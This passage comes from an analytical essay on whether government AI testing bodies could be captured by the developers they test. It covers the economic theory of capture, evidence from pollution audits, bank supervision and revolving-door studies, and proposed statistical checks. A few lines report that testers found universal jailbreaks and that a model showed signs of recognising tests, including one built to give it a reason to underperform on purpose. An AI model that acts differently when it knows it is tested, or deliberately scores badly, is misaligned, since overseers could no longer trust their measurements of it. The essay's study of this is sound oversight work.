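Neither the American nor the British testing body has a statute that sets out its duties, so anyone who alleges corrosion has to rely mainly on the public-interest baseline, which requires a benchmark written in advance. Founding documents can help. For example, the British government justified its institute partly by saying that developers' own safety research met no common standard. If the institute later let each company choose its own tests, it would be departing from that stated purpose.

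### What Carpenter found at the Food and Drug Administration

Daniel Carpenter developed the idea of corrosive capture in a study of how the FDA regulates medicines. The agency decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. In *Corrosive Capture?* (2014), Carpenter accepts that this power makes capture plausible at first sight, because large, established companies seem well placed to use it against competitors. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reported that many critics of the drug industry thought its money had compromised the FDA's oversight, while patient groups and investors accused the agency of over-regulation.

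In a chapter of his book with Moss, Carpenter found no good evidence of entry-barrier capture. He examined the political history of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, including votes in Congress. Industry groups opposed the reform and women's organisations supported the agency, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that drug companies acquired the regulation for their own benefit. He also used statistical models of how long the FDA took to review new drugs, accounting for the company's size and whether it was foreign or American.

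Even a clear advantage for large companies would not have proved capture, because Carpenter had already shown mathematically that product approval can favour them when nobody has captured the regulator.

The study gives more support to a charge of corrosive capture. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviewing their products. According to Wallach, Carpenter saw some merit in the idea that dependence on these fees had let the industry's political organisations shape the debate about drug regulation, leading to hurried, lax reviews and a deregulatory culture. *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, an article from the watchdog group POGO, describes one route for this influence. The agency and the industry negotiate over the fees, and the negotiations produce recommendations for Congress and a letter setting out the agency's goals. Carpenter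 told POGO that the system was "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda".

The evidence for corrosive capture is plausible but not conclusive. AIDS activists also pressed the FDA for faster approvals, so some of the hurry had public support. Extra money can also shorten reviews without any loss of care, by paying for more reviewers. Political pressure is a further complication. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) argues that the fees expose the agency to industry influence without protecting it from political dysfunction, since it stops collecting them when the government shuts down. Carpenter's case against entry-barrier capture is therefore firmer than the case for corrosive capture, but an investigator who had tested only for entry barriers would have cleared the agency too soon.

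### Whether resisting regulation counts as capture

Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, objects to extending the term in this way. Moss and Carpenter report his argument that "capture" once meant taking control of regulation to use it against competitors, whereas firms now mostly try to weaken regulation to save money. Posner suggested retiring the term for the sake of clarity, and Wallach thinks this is sensible. An AI developer that argues against compulsory tests, challenges them in court or declines to hand over a model is resisting regulation, and calling this "capture" would express disapproval without adding information.

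Posner is right about resistance, but it amounts to corrosive capture only if it repeatedly changes what officials do, at the public's expense. Suppose a developer withholds its next model after a harsh report. If the testers announce that they have lost access and keep their methods unchanged, the developer has obstructed them without capturing them. If they make their tests easier in order to regain access, and do so each time the developer complains, the developer is directing their work.

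Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses "capture" to mean the subversion of agencies by the firms they regulate, as if the firms had "made war on the regulatory agency and won the war". An agency that companies have worn down until it stops doing its job fits this definition well. Posner excludes regulation that legislators designed to protect firms from competition, because in that case nobody has subverted the agency.

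The disagreement is therefore partly about words, and a critic can avoid it by saying "corrosive capture" and describing the conduct. Wallach also worries that the broader term gives scholarly authority to campaigns for more regulation, as the older term did to campaigns for less. The best safeguard is to apply the same three-part test to claims of corrosive capture.

### Weak and strong capture

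Moss and Carpenter use simple arithmetic to define how serious capture is. B stands for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, and C for the loss due to capture, which can be a reduction in benefits or an addition to costs. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for a cutoff, the net benefit that the regulation must reach to be preferable to the alternative. A regulation is worth having without capture if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if it reverses this result, so that

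B − K − C < η.

Otherwise it is weak. The largest loss that still counts as weak is B − K − η.

Suppose a testing body prevents 100 units of harm, while its budget and the delays it causes amount to a loss of 40. If the alternative is no testing, η is 0, and capture is strong when it reduces the body's net benefit by more than 60. A reduction of 25 is weak capture, because the body still does 35 units of net good, while a reduction of 70 is strong capture, because the net result is −10 and the public would be better off without the body.

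Whether capture counts as strong can depend on the alternative to the body. If the government could replace the body with one that delivers 50 units of net benefit after setup costs, η becomes 50 and any loss above 10 is strong capture. The loss of 25 units, which was weak capture before, is now strong. In their verbal definitions, Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the regulation is still better than none, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a replacement. A body that delivers 35 units when a replacement could deliver 50 meets both definitions. Anyone who alleges strong capture should therefore state what they are comparing the body with.

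Moss and Carpenter also distinguish pervasive capture, where C is large, from limited capture, where it is small. Pervasive capture can still be weak if the regulation is valuable enough. For example, a body that averts 1,000 units of harm at a cost of 40 could lose 500 to capture and still do 460 units of net good. Limited capture can be strong if the regulation was barely worth having. If a body averts 45 units of harm at a cost of 40, losing only 10 to capture leaves the public 5 units worse off than if the body didn't exist. They expect pervasive capture usually to be strong and limited capture usually to be weak, and they suspect that strong capture and pervasive capture are both quite rare.

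The number of decisions that companies influence also doesn't measure the size of the loss. A developer might obtain trivial changes to half of a body's reports, or remove a single warning that would have prevented a disaster. In ProMarket, however, Carpenter himself calls capture "strong" when industry effectively writes and carries out the policy, which describes the extent of its control but not whether the public is worse off. He describes the FDA's regulation of medical devices as weak capture in this sense.

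### Uncertain benefits and false reassurance

Nobody knows how much harm AI testing averts. That depends on how likely a dangerous model is, how much damage it would do, whether testers would find the danger, and whether anyone would act on their report. Reasonable estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The table shows the net benefit if capture destroys 25% or 70% of the benefit of testing, with the cost kept at 40 and the cutoff at 0.

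| Harm averted by honest testing | Net benefit without capture | Net benefit if capture destroys 25% of the benefit | Net benefit if capture destroys 70% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −10 | −17.5 | −31 |
| 100 | 60 | 35 | −10 |
| 300 | 260 | 185 | 50 |

If testing averts only 30 units of harm, the body is not worth its cost even when it is honest, so capture is not the main reason to close it. If testing averts 300 units, capture that destroys 70% of the benefit is still weak. Two people could agree on everything the companies did and still disagree about whether the capture is strong, only because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

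Publishing the break-even point is better than pretending to know the benefit, because readers can apply their own estimates of the danger. If capture destroys 70% of the benefit, the body is still worth having only if honest testing would avert more than about 133 units of harm (40 divided by 0.3). If capture destroys 25%, the break-even point is about 53 units.

The table also implies that the more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case for keeping even a badly captured tester. That holds only if a lenient test does no harm, but such a test can make people less careful. According to Carpenter's study, a regulator with power over market entry can give the public false confidence in unsafe products. Suppose a minister drops a planned restriction, or a hospital connects an AI model to its patient records, because of a favourable report that the developer influenced. C must then include the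 resulting harm as well as the lost benefit, and can exceed B.

If capture destroys 70% of the benefit and false reassurance causes further harm equal to 40% of the benefit, C is 110% of B. The net result is −50 when honest testing would avert 100 units of harm, and −70 when it would avert 300. The captured body then does more damage when AI is more dangerous, the reverse of the pattern in the table.

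The loss from capture therefore depends largely on whether anyone relies on the results. Investigators can check whether ministers, developers or customers cited a favourable test when they dropped a precaution. A body that everyone ignores gives little false reassurance, though it also averts little harm. Honest tests can also mislead people, so only the extra false reassurance caused by the companies' influence counts as a loss from capture.

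### What corrosion would look like at a testing body

Corrosion at a testing body could affect what the testers choose to examine, how they run tests and write reports, whether they check that developers have fixed problems, and what they publish. The examples below are hypothetical, and each sign of corrosion also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What an investigator might see | Innocent explanation |
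|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Testers stop checking whether models can help make biological weapons | Another agency has taken over this work, or earlier tests produced little useful information |
| Shorter access | Testers get a model three days before release, when they used to get three weeks | Better automated tools have made testing faster, or the model differs little from the previous one |
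| Softer wording | A draft describes a weakness as "serious", and the final report describes it as "notable" | The developer partly fixed the weakness, or a reviewer found that the evidence did not support the stronger word |
| Fewer follow-ups | Testers report a flaw and never check whether the developer fixed it | A more dangerous model arrived, and the staff moved to it |
| Unpublished findings | Testers complete a study, and the body publishes nothing | The details would help attackers, or the developer needs time to fix the problem |

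Someone with access to the records can easily check most of the innocent explanations. If another agency took over the biological tests, it should have results. If better tools made three days sufficient, the testers should be able to complete roughly the same tests as before. If a developer needed time for repairs, publication should follow the repairs. A failed check rules out one innocent explanation, but it does not prove that a company caused the change, since a budget cut or a minister's order could have done so.

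The signs are also not independent. Testers who have only three days with a model will probably test for fewer risks, reach more tentative conclusions and have less to follow up.

Corrosion can also happen without any change in a testing body's work. Carpenter and Moss describe banks choosing their legal form or market to get the least rigorous regulator. A developer with a choice between two governments' testers could give early access to the more lenient ones. But a company might also prefer its own government's testers because they can handle classified material, so a record of which testers received each model first would be only initial evidence.

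### From diagnosis to remedy

A weakly captured body should be repaired. It still does more good than harm, so it has resisted the companies to some extent, and Moss and Carpenter warn that reforms must take account of this. The right repair depends on how the influence works. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that dividing oversight between several regulators makes collusion harder, because each regulator has only part of the information and therefore less discretion to misuse. But in Nolan McCarty's model, regulators depend on industry because they lack expertise, and dividing them could leave each one more dependent.

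A government that suspects its AI testers of collusion might therefore benefit from creating a second team. If the problem is instead that its testers can't understand the models without the developers' help, it would do better to train and keep its own experts. Cuéllar's research supports this second approach, since he attributes the relative independence of three US public health agencies partly to the scientific expertise they had built up themselves. Whitehouse and Leach (2013), in *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also suggest that prevention may do the most good when someone detects capture before a catastrophe or while it is still mild.

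Strong entry-barrier capture may justify abolishing the regulation, because the regulation itself causes the harm. If a compulsory test keeps small developers out of the market and finds no dangers, ending it would let them compete without reducing safety. The government could still keep the testers for voluntary work or research.

Critics often recommend abolition without showing that the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a 2002 study in which the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues concluded from data on many countries that strict rules for starting a business brought no visible social benefits. Djankov and others at the World Bank then set up a programme that encouraged governments to relax such rules. Carpenter and Moss object that the study compared only good regulation and captured regulation, and ignored everything in between.

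Strong corrosive capture, where companies have made a testing body useless, points toward replacing the body, because abolishing it would give them the lack of scrutiny they wanted. Moss and Carpenter cite the US Department of the Interior, which replaced the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and France, which replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator. But a new agency may face the same pressure as the old one. Carrigan found that elected leaders had been pushing the Minerals Management Service toward oil production for years, and its replacement would answer to the same kind of leaders.

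A replacement also has to remove whatever gave the companies their influence. If a new AI testing body still depended on developers' goodwill for access, developers could put the same pressure on it, and the government would have spent money without fixing the problem. A legal right to test models before release would help more than a new name or director. Passing such a law takes time, and a captured body could keep giving false reassurance in the meantime. The government could limit the damage by telling the body to stop vouching for the safety of models while its staff continued to test them.

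## Measuring whether test results lean toward the companies

To show corrosive capture, a critic first has to show that a testing body's results lean toward the companies. One mild report is not enough, because outsiders do not know how dangerous the model was. Economists studying pollution auditors and bank supervisors faced the same problem and made progress by comparing two measurements of the same factory or bank. An investigator could do something similar with AI models, starting from a benchmark written in advance.

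### Fixing the benchmark in advance

For test results, a benchmark consists of a danger threshold, a test protocol and a reporting rule. A body might decide that a model is dangerous if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The protocol would allow 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt and forbid the testers to stop early. The reporting rule would require the body to send the result to ministers within five days, whatever it was.

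A threshold, a protocol and a reporting rule each remove an opportunity to soften the result. Without a threshold, the testers could describe 5 successes out of 10 as "some capability". Without a protocol, they could stop when the score suited them. A model that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of failing its first three attempts, and a tester who stopped there would report it as harmless. Without a reporting rule, the body could run several tests and report only the mildest result.

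The AI Security Institute has released optstop, a program that keeps a test running until the estimate is precise or stable enough. If testers commit to such a program beforehand, nobody can end a test because they like the current score. NIST has also advised testers to state which statistical model they use to analyse their results, which is another choice to make in advance.

Written thresholds vary in how much room they leave for judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) sets a precise one for a biology test in which the model has to find which of five proteins binds to a target. OpenAI treats 30% as the score that would indicate a worrying change, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, scored 7.6%. The card's threshold for the highest level of cyber danger is less precise. One way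 for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people could reasonably disagree about what number counts as "many". OpenAI wrote both thresholds, so a government body that adopted them would be letting a company set part of the standard for its own products.

Officials may have good reasons to keep a threshold secret, but they can still set it before testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard. A simpler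 safeguard would be to leave a dated copy of the threshold with an inspector general before testing begins, so that an auditor could check whether anyone changed it after learning the result.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best measurement of lenient testing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit, and each has chosen and paid its own auditor. In an experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

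The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Other plants reported paying about 24,000. Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this type then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to verify a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. Toward the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors that this could happen.

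The old system was badly biased. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the back-checks did. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

A cluster of results just under a limit can have causes other than false reporting. Duflo and colleagues considered two. Plants might have reduced their pollution only as far as the law required, or the industry might have captured the regulator and obtained a limit that plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the back-checks should also have clustered just under the limit, but they did not.

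Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the drop was not due to better auditors. The plants, mainly the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports. But some bias remained, since 39% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles at plants under the new system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

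The experiment shows that the auditors' results were shifted toward the companies, and that changing the auditors' circumstances removed most of the shift. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised that part.

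The experiment provides less evidence about capture. The auditors were private firms, so their bias does not show that industry controlled the regulator. The regulator helped run the experiment and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the previous year. The researchers also did not record plants asking for false readings. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report a low reading without being asked.

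Auditors may also have reported some false readings to save money. Plants often paid them less than it cost to measure pollution properly, and the back-checks found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported, as well as more dirty ones. An auditor who never took a sample might write "just under the limit" for any plant, clean or dirty, because that number attracts little attention and costs nothing to produce.

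### State and federal supervisors at the same banks

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studies bank supervisors using a rotation that is close to random assignment. Under a 1994 law, US state and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks that are in reasonable health, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. After each visit, the examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, the bank cannot choose the friendlier one, and neither supervisor should consistently come in the bank's bad years.

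Between 1996 and 2010, federal bank supervisors were clearly tougher than state supervisors, making 62% of the downgrades to the states' 38%. State supervisors then partly reversed this by making more of the upgrades. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

A gap between state and federal ratings could mean that state supervisors were too soft or that federal examiners were too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and a bank was about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble if its past gap between state and federal ratings was one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leniency caused the trouble, but the pattern suggests that the state supervisors had been too soft.

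They then tested three explanations for the softness, which they called control, confusion and corruption. Control means that state officials wanted to protect the local economy, and it had the most support. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. Confusion means a lack of money or skill, and the gap was smaller in states that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners. Corruption, which included capture and the revolving door, had no support. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were less lenient, the opposite of what the revolving-door theory predicts.

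The first and final versions of the paper both found that the state supervisors were more lenient, but they differed on the cause. In the first version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. In the final version, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) reported no support for regulators' self-interest as a cause.

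The final version doesn't rule out capture either. Its measures of corruption, such as officials' convictions and the career moves that examiners listed online, describe whole states, so they would miss a bank that put pressure on one examiner. The paper also uses moves into finance as a sign of both corruption and examiners' quality. State supervisors were especially lenient toward large banks, which fits all three explanations because large banks pay higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand.

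### Adapting the designs to AI models

The equivalent of a back-check is a blind re-test, in which a second team tests the same AI model without knowing the first result. The second team needs an exact copy of the model, because developers keep changing theirs. OpenAI warns in its card that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before. The second team also needs the same computing budget, time and access, or its results will also reflect those differences.

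Investigators should choose the models for re-testing at random. If they re-test only the models that passed, they will probably find more danger than the first testers did, even if those testers were honest. Every test has some random error, so models whose danger scores were low by chance are more likely to have passed. Their scores will tend to be higher on the second test.

Testing AI models in secret is harder than inspecting factories was in Gujarat, where colleges could arrive unannounced. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can see who is using it. After release, testers could buy access as ordinary customers, but they would be testing the public version with all its safeguards, while the first team may have had a version with fewer.

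The change in who paid the auditors matters more for private evaluators that developers hire, because governments already pay their own testers. Random assignment would still be useful inside a government body. A team that always tests the same developer's models has a relationship with that developer to protect, and a different team each time would have less to lose by writing a harsh report.

AI models improve faster than banks do, so rotation needs some care. If one team tests a developer's first and third models and another tests the second and fourth, the second team will usually test the more capable model and may look stricter for that reason. Starting each team with half of the developers would largely remove this problem. Developers might also prepare for the team they expect, as the banks did. Banks' reported profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal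 examination. This made federal supervisors look less strict than they were, so the true gap was probably larger than the measured one.

Two national bodies can also test the same model, provided they work separately. The American and British bodies assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, which let them share expertise but gave investigators only one result, with no second result to compare it to. If they tested separately and disagreed, evidence from after the model's release could help show which body was wrong, just as later bank failures helped to show which supervisor had been wrong. An investigator could count the serious flaws that outside researchers later found in models each body had passed.

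Comparing how a body treats different developers can reveal favouritism, but not equal leniency toward all of them. The comparison also has to separate test results from government decisions. The news site Forkast pointed out that the US government disabled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 over ways around its safeguards, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly despite British findings of possibly more severe workarounds. That difference may be unfair, but it arose after the testing, so testers who had described both models accurately would not be responsible for it.

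### An example with invented numbers

A testing body has tested 20 models against a danger threshold. Investigators decide in advance to count a result as "just under" if it lies between 75% and 100% of the threshold, as in Gujarat. From blind re-tests of earlier models, they expect 3 of the 20 results to fall there. If each result independently has a 15% chance of doing so, the probability of finding 7 or more is

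P(X ≥ 7) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(20 − k), for k from 7 to 20, which is about 0.022.

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k results out of 20. A count of 7 would therefore arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Chance alone is a poor explanation, so the investigators need to look for another. The 2% figure is not the probability that the testers are honest.

The answer depends heavily on the expected number. If we expect honest testing to put 5 of the 20 results just under the threshold, the probability of 7 or more is about 21%, which is unremarkable. Someone who chose between 3 and 5 after seeing the results could make the body look either suspicious or innocent.

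Even if 3 is the right expectation for models that nobody has tuned, an honest tester could still record 7, because developers who know the threshold have a reason to stay below it. A developer might test a model internally, find that it scores 10% above the threshold, and adjust its training until it scores 5% below. If several developers did this, results would cluster just under the threshold even if the testers reported them accurately. The adjustments might also make the models safer.

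A blind re-test helps separate these explanations. Suppose a second team re-tests 12 of the models and finds more danger in 10 of them and less in 2. If the two tests were equally strict, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or more heads in 12 tosses is (66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 1.9%. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would also have been surprising, so the two-sided sign test doubles this to 3.9%.

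The investigators now have good evidence that the first tests were milder, but they don't know why. A company may have asked for milder tests, a minister may have told the body to finish quickly, or the first team may have been less skilled. The developers may also have trained their models on the tasks the first team used, in which case a second team with fresh tasks would find more danger even if the first had done everything properly.

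Re-testing on both the original tasks and new ones would narrow this down:

| Re-test on the original tasks | Re-test on new tasks | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Also clusters just under the threshold | Also clusters just under the threshold | Developers kept their models' real capabilities below the threshold, or someone set it where the models would pass |
| Also clusters just under the threshold | Finds more danger | Developers tuned their models to the original tasks |
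| Finds more danger | Finds more danger | The first team was lenient, or had less skill, time, computing or access |

Capture could explain the first row as well as the third. If companies persuaded officials to set a convenient threshold, honest testing against it would never reveal the problem. Only a benchmark from a source other than those officials could. The third row is closest to the Gujarat result, but that pattern can also have several innocent causes. Identifying the actual cause requires evidence about who influenced the testers.

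### Few models and changing tests

The Gujarat researchers had hundreds of plants with several pollutants each. An AI testing body may see only a dozen important models in a year, so many real biases will go unnoticed. If leniency doubled the share of results just under the threshold from 15% to 30%, a set of 20 results would contain 7 or more of them only about 39% of the time. Even if five out of five re-tests leaned the same way, the two-sided probability would be 6%, which misses the usual 5% standard for significance.

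The number of independent observations may be even smaller. GPT-5.6, for example, is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which come from one developer and share many safeguards. Counting them as three independent cases would overstate the evidence.

Looking in many places also makes it easy to find a false pattern. An investigator who ran the clustering test on ten unrelated dangers, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. The benchmark should therefore specify which dangers to examine.

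Tests change too, often for good reasons. OpenAI replaced its older hacking exercises with a harder set of 63 because its models had solved most of the old ones. It also revised its tests of whether a model can help improve AI, after finding that one included problems that could not be solved under the test conditions. Changes like these make old and new scores hard to compare. A lower score on the new tests could mean a safer model, harder tests or an attempt to hide a danger. Running the old and new tests on the same model for one round would show how the scores relate.

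Repeated tests can disagree by chance alone. In the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British institute reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, gives GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10. A difference of one success is too small to support any conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same simulation in 7 of 10 attempts, which is a much clearer change.

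Differences in access and computing power are harder to correct for. For GPT-5.6, the British testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy, the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and how its filters classified each message. A team without this information would probably need longer to find the same flaws. Computing power also affects results. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, it allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on shorter cyber tasks and 100 million on the longer simulations, and the model was still improving when it reached those limits.

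A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In tests by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed signs that the model knew it was being tested, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. In one test that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score badly on purpose, these signs appeared in 52% of samples, compared with none when the reason was absent. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, so its awareness did not visibly change the result. But if another model recognised an official test and not the re-test, it could produce a gap in scores that an investigator would blame on the testers.

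### What developers' system cards can show

Transformer, for example, found that developers' system cards credited vulnerabilities to the British institute and none to the US centre. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card supports this. The British testers found "universal jailbreaks", which work across many forbidden requests, in every round of testing, often within hours. The card's sections on cyber capabilities and safeguards report no tests by the US centre.

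The cards suggest one reason for the difference, that the two bodies did different work, so the difference does not show that the US centre is lenient toward OpenAI. Both tested GPT-5.5 before its release. According to OpenAI, the US centre examined the model's cyber and biological capabilities, while the British institute examined its cyber capabilities and the safeguards against misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British team found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Testers measuring what a model can do with its refusals reduced are not looking for flaws of that kind.

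The US centre has looked for such flaws and found them. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with finding two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security*, a repost of the company's statement (2025), says that an attack using them got past the product's protections about half the time. This one case doesn't show that the centre was equally frank in 2026, but it is evidence that its testers sometimes report findings a company would dislike.

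Both bodies tested GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, and the US centre's verdict was not obviously softer than the British institute's. The US centre's experts saw a "marginal increase" over the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. The British institute called GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its shorter cyber tasks, but said the model's lead was within the margin of error. On the hardest of those tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, plus or minus 15.9 points, and GPT-5.4 in 52.4%, plus or minus 19.2, so the ranges overlap. OpenAI's system card gives the British scores in detail but no figures for the US centre's tests. OpenAI published both summaries in that card, so readers cannot tell how much detail either body originally supplied.

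The US centre's much smaller budget and staff could alone explain much of the contrast in vulnerabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers at both bodies find on average one vulnerability for every four weeks of work. If the British spend 24 weeks of staff time on a model and the Americans spend 4, the British should expect to find 6 and the Americans 1. If discoveries come at random at that rate, the Americans will find none about 37% of the time, even if they are not lenient.

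According to Transformer, the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The assessments NIST lists for that year cover Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, so outsiders have no recent public series of the centre's results on American models to examine for clustering. They also cannot tell whether the centre missed a vulnerability or reported it privately.

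The centre's files could show which of these explanations is right. If they contain serious flaws that the system cards omit, the public record is incomplete and the testers did their job. If they show that the centre spent only a few days on safeguards, or was not assigned to test them, the shortage of findings is probably due to capacity or the division of work. It would be more worrying if, in a blind re-test, a second team with the same model, access and budget repeatedly found dangers that the centre's private reports had missed or played down.

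## Tracing influence from companies to a testing body's decisions

A blind re-test can show that a testing body's results favor the companies, but it can't show that a company caused this. To establish the cause, an investigator has to document that a company wanted a change, that it asked for the change or offered something in return, that the body then changed course, and that it would not have done so otherwise.

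The company's wish is the easiest link to establish, but it adds little because a motive doesn't prove influence. Requests and offers leave emails, meeting notes and draft contracts. An investigator can find a change of course by comparing dated drafts. The last link requires a different comparison, for example with how the body treated another company.

The whole chain is less certain than its links, so a critic who is fairly sure of every link may still have no better than an even chance of being right about the whole. Suppose an investigator thinks each of the four links is 80% likely, given the ones before it. The probability that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If the company's wish is certain, the probability rises only to 51%.

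Researchers have mostly tried to trace influence by following officials who take jobs in the industry and by comparing what companies request with what agencies then do.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide which inventions get patents. Many leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Within each specialised unit, the office assigns applications roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked.

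Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure comes from the strictest analysis, which compares each examiner's decisions about the future employer with the same examiner's decisions about other firms, and adjusts for some firms winning more patents from all examiners.

Even this gap need not come from a wish for a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

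y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much patent protection the examiner grants a firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. Together, η and ε make up the protection the examiner honestly thinks the firm deserves, but only η may be correlated with x. An examiner who admires a firm's work might approve its applications and also want to join it, so the data would show favourable treatment even if the hope of a job had no effect (θ = 0). Tabakovic and Wollmann define capture as θ being greater than zero, so they had to rule out admiration as the explanation.

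They did this with several further comparisons. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal code as the firm that did, granting them 6.2% to 11% more patents. An examiner looking for work in Chicago would have reason to please several Chicago firms. The favour shown to future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, although examiners have no obvious reason to admire firms more in a boom. Examiners who later left the patent office, unlike those who stayed, also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working.

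The extra patents seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standard for these firms.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job made officials lenient. It is weaker evidence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the study does not show that the law firms did anything to obtain the leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit agreements. An examiner may simply want to avoid annoying a prospective employer.

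### SEC lawyers and the firms that hired them

A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, suggests the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, which often defend clients against the SEC.

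deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by the damages that the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the company's chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms were associated with larger awards than their colleagues. On the other two measures they were no different.

The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialised in fighting the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. These firms apparently wanted people who knew the SEC's rules well, and lawyers could demonstrate that by winning. Talent might explain part of the result, since good lawyers win more and get more job offers, although the study controlled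 for education and experience and found tougher enforcement only among lawyers who joined the specialist firms.

On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff. Connections would be worth most to an employer in those circumstances.

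The study covers only cases the SEC had already decided to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group POGO, told The New York Times that POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". The study also doesn't cover the SEC's leaders. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025), they worry that the heads of the SEC's divisions may bring cultural biases with them. At an AI testing body, too, the people who choose which models and risks to examine may matter more than those who run the tests.

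### How both results can be true

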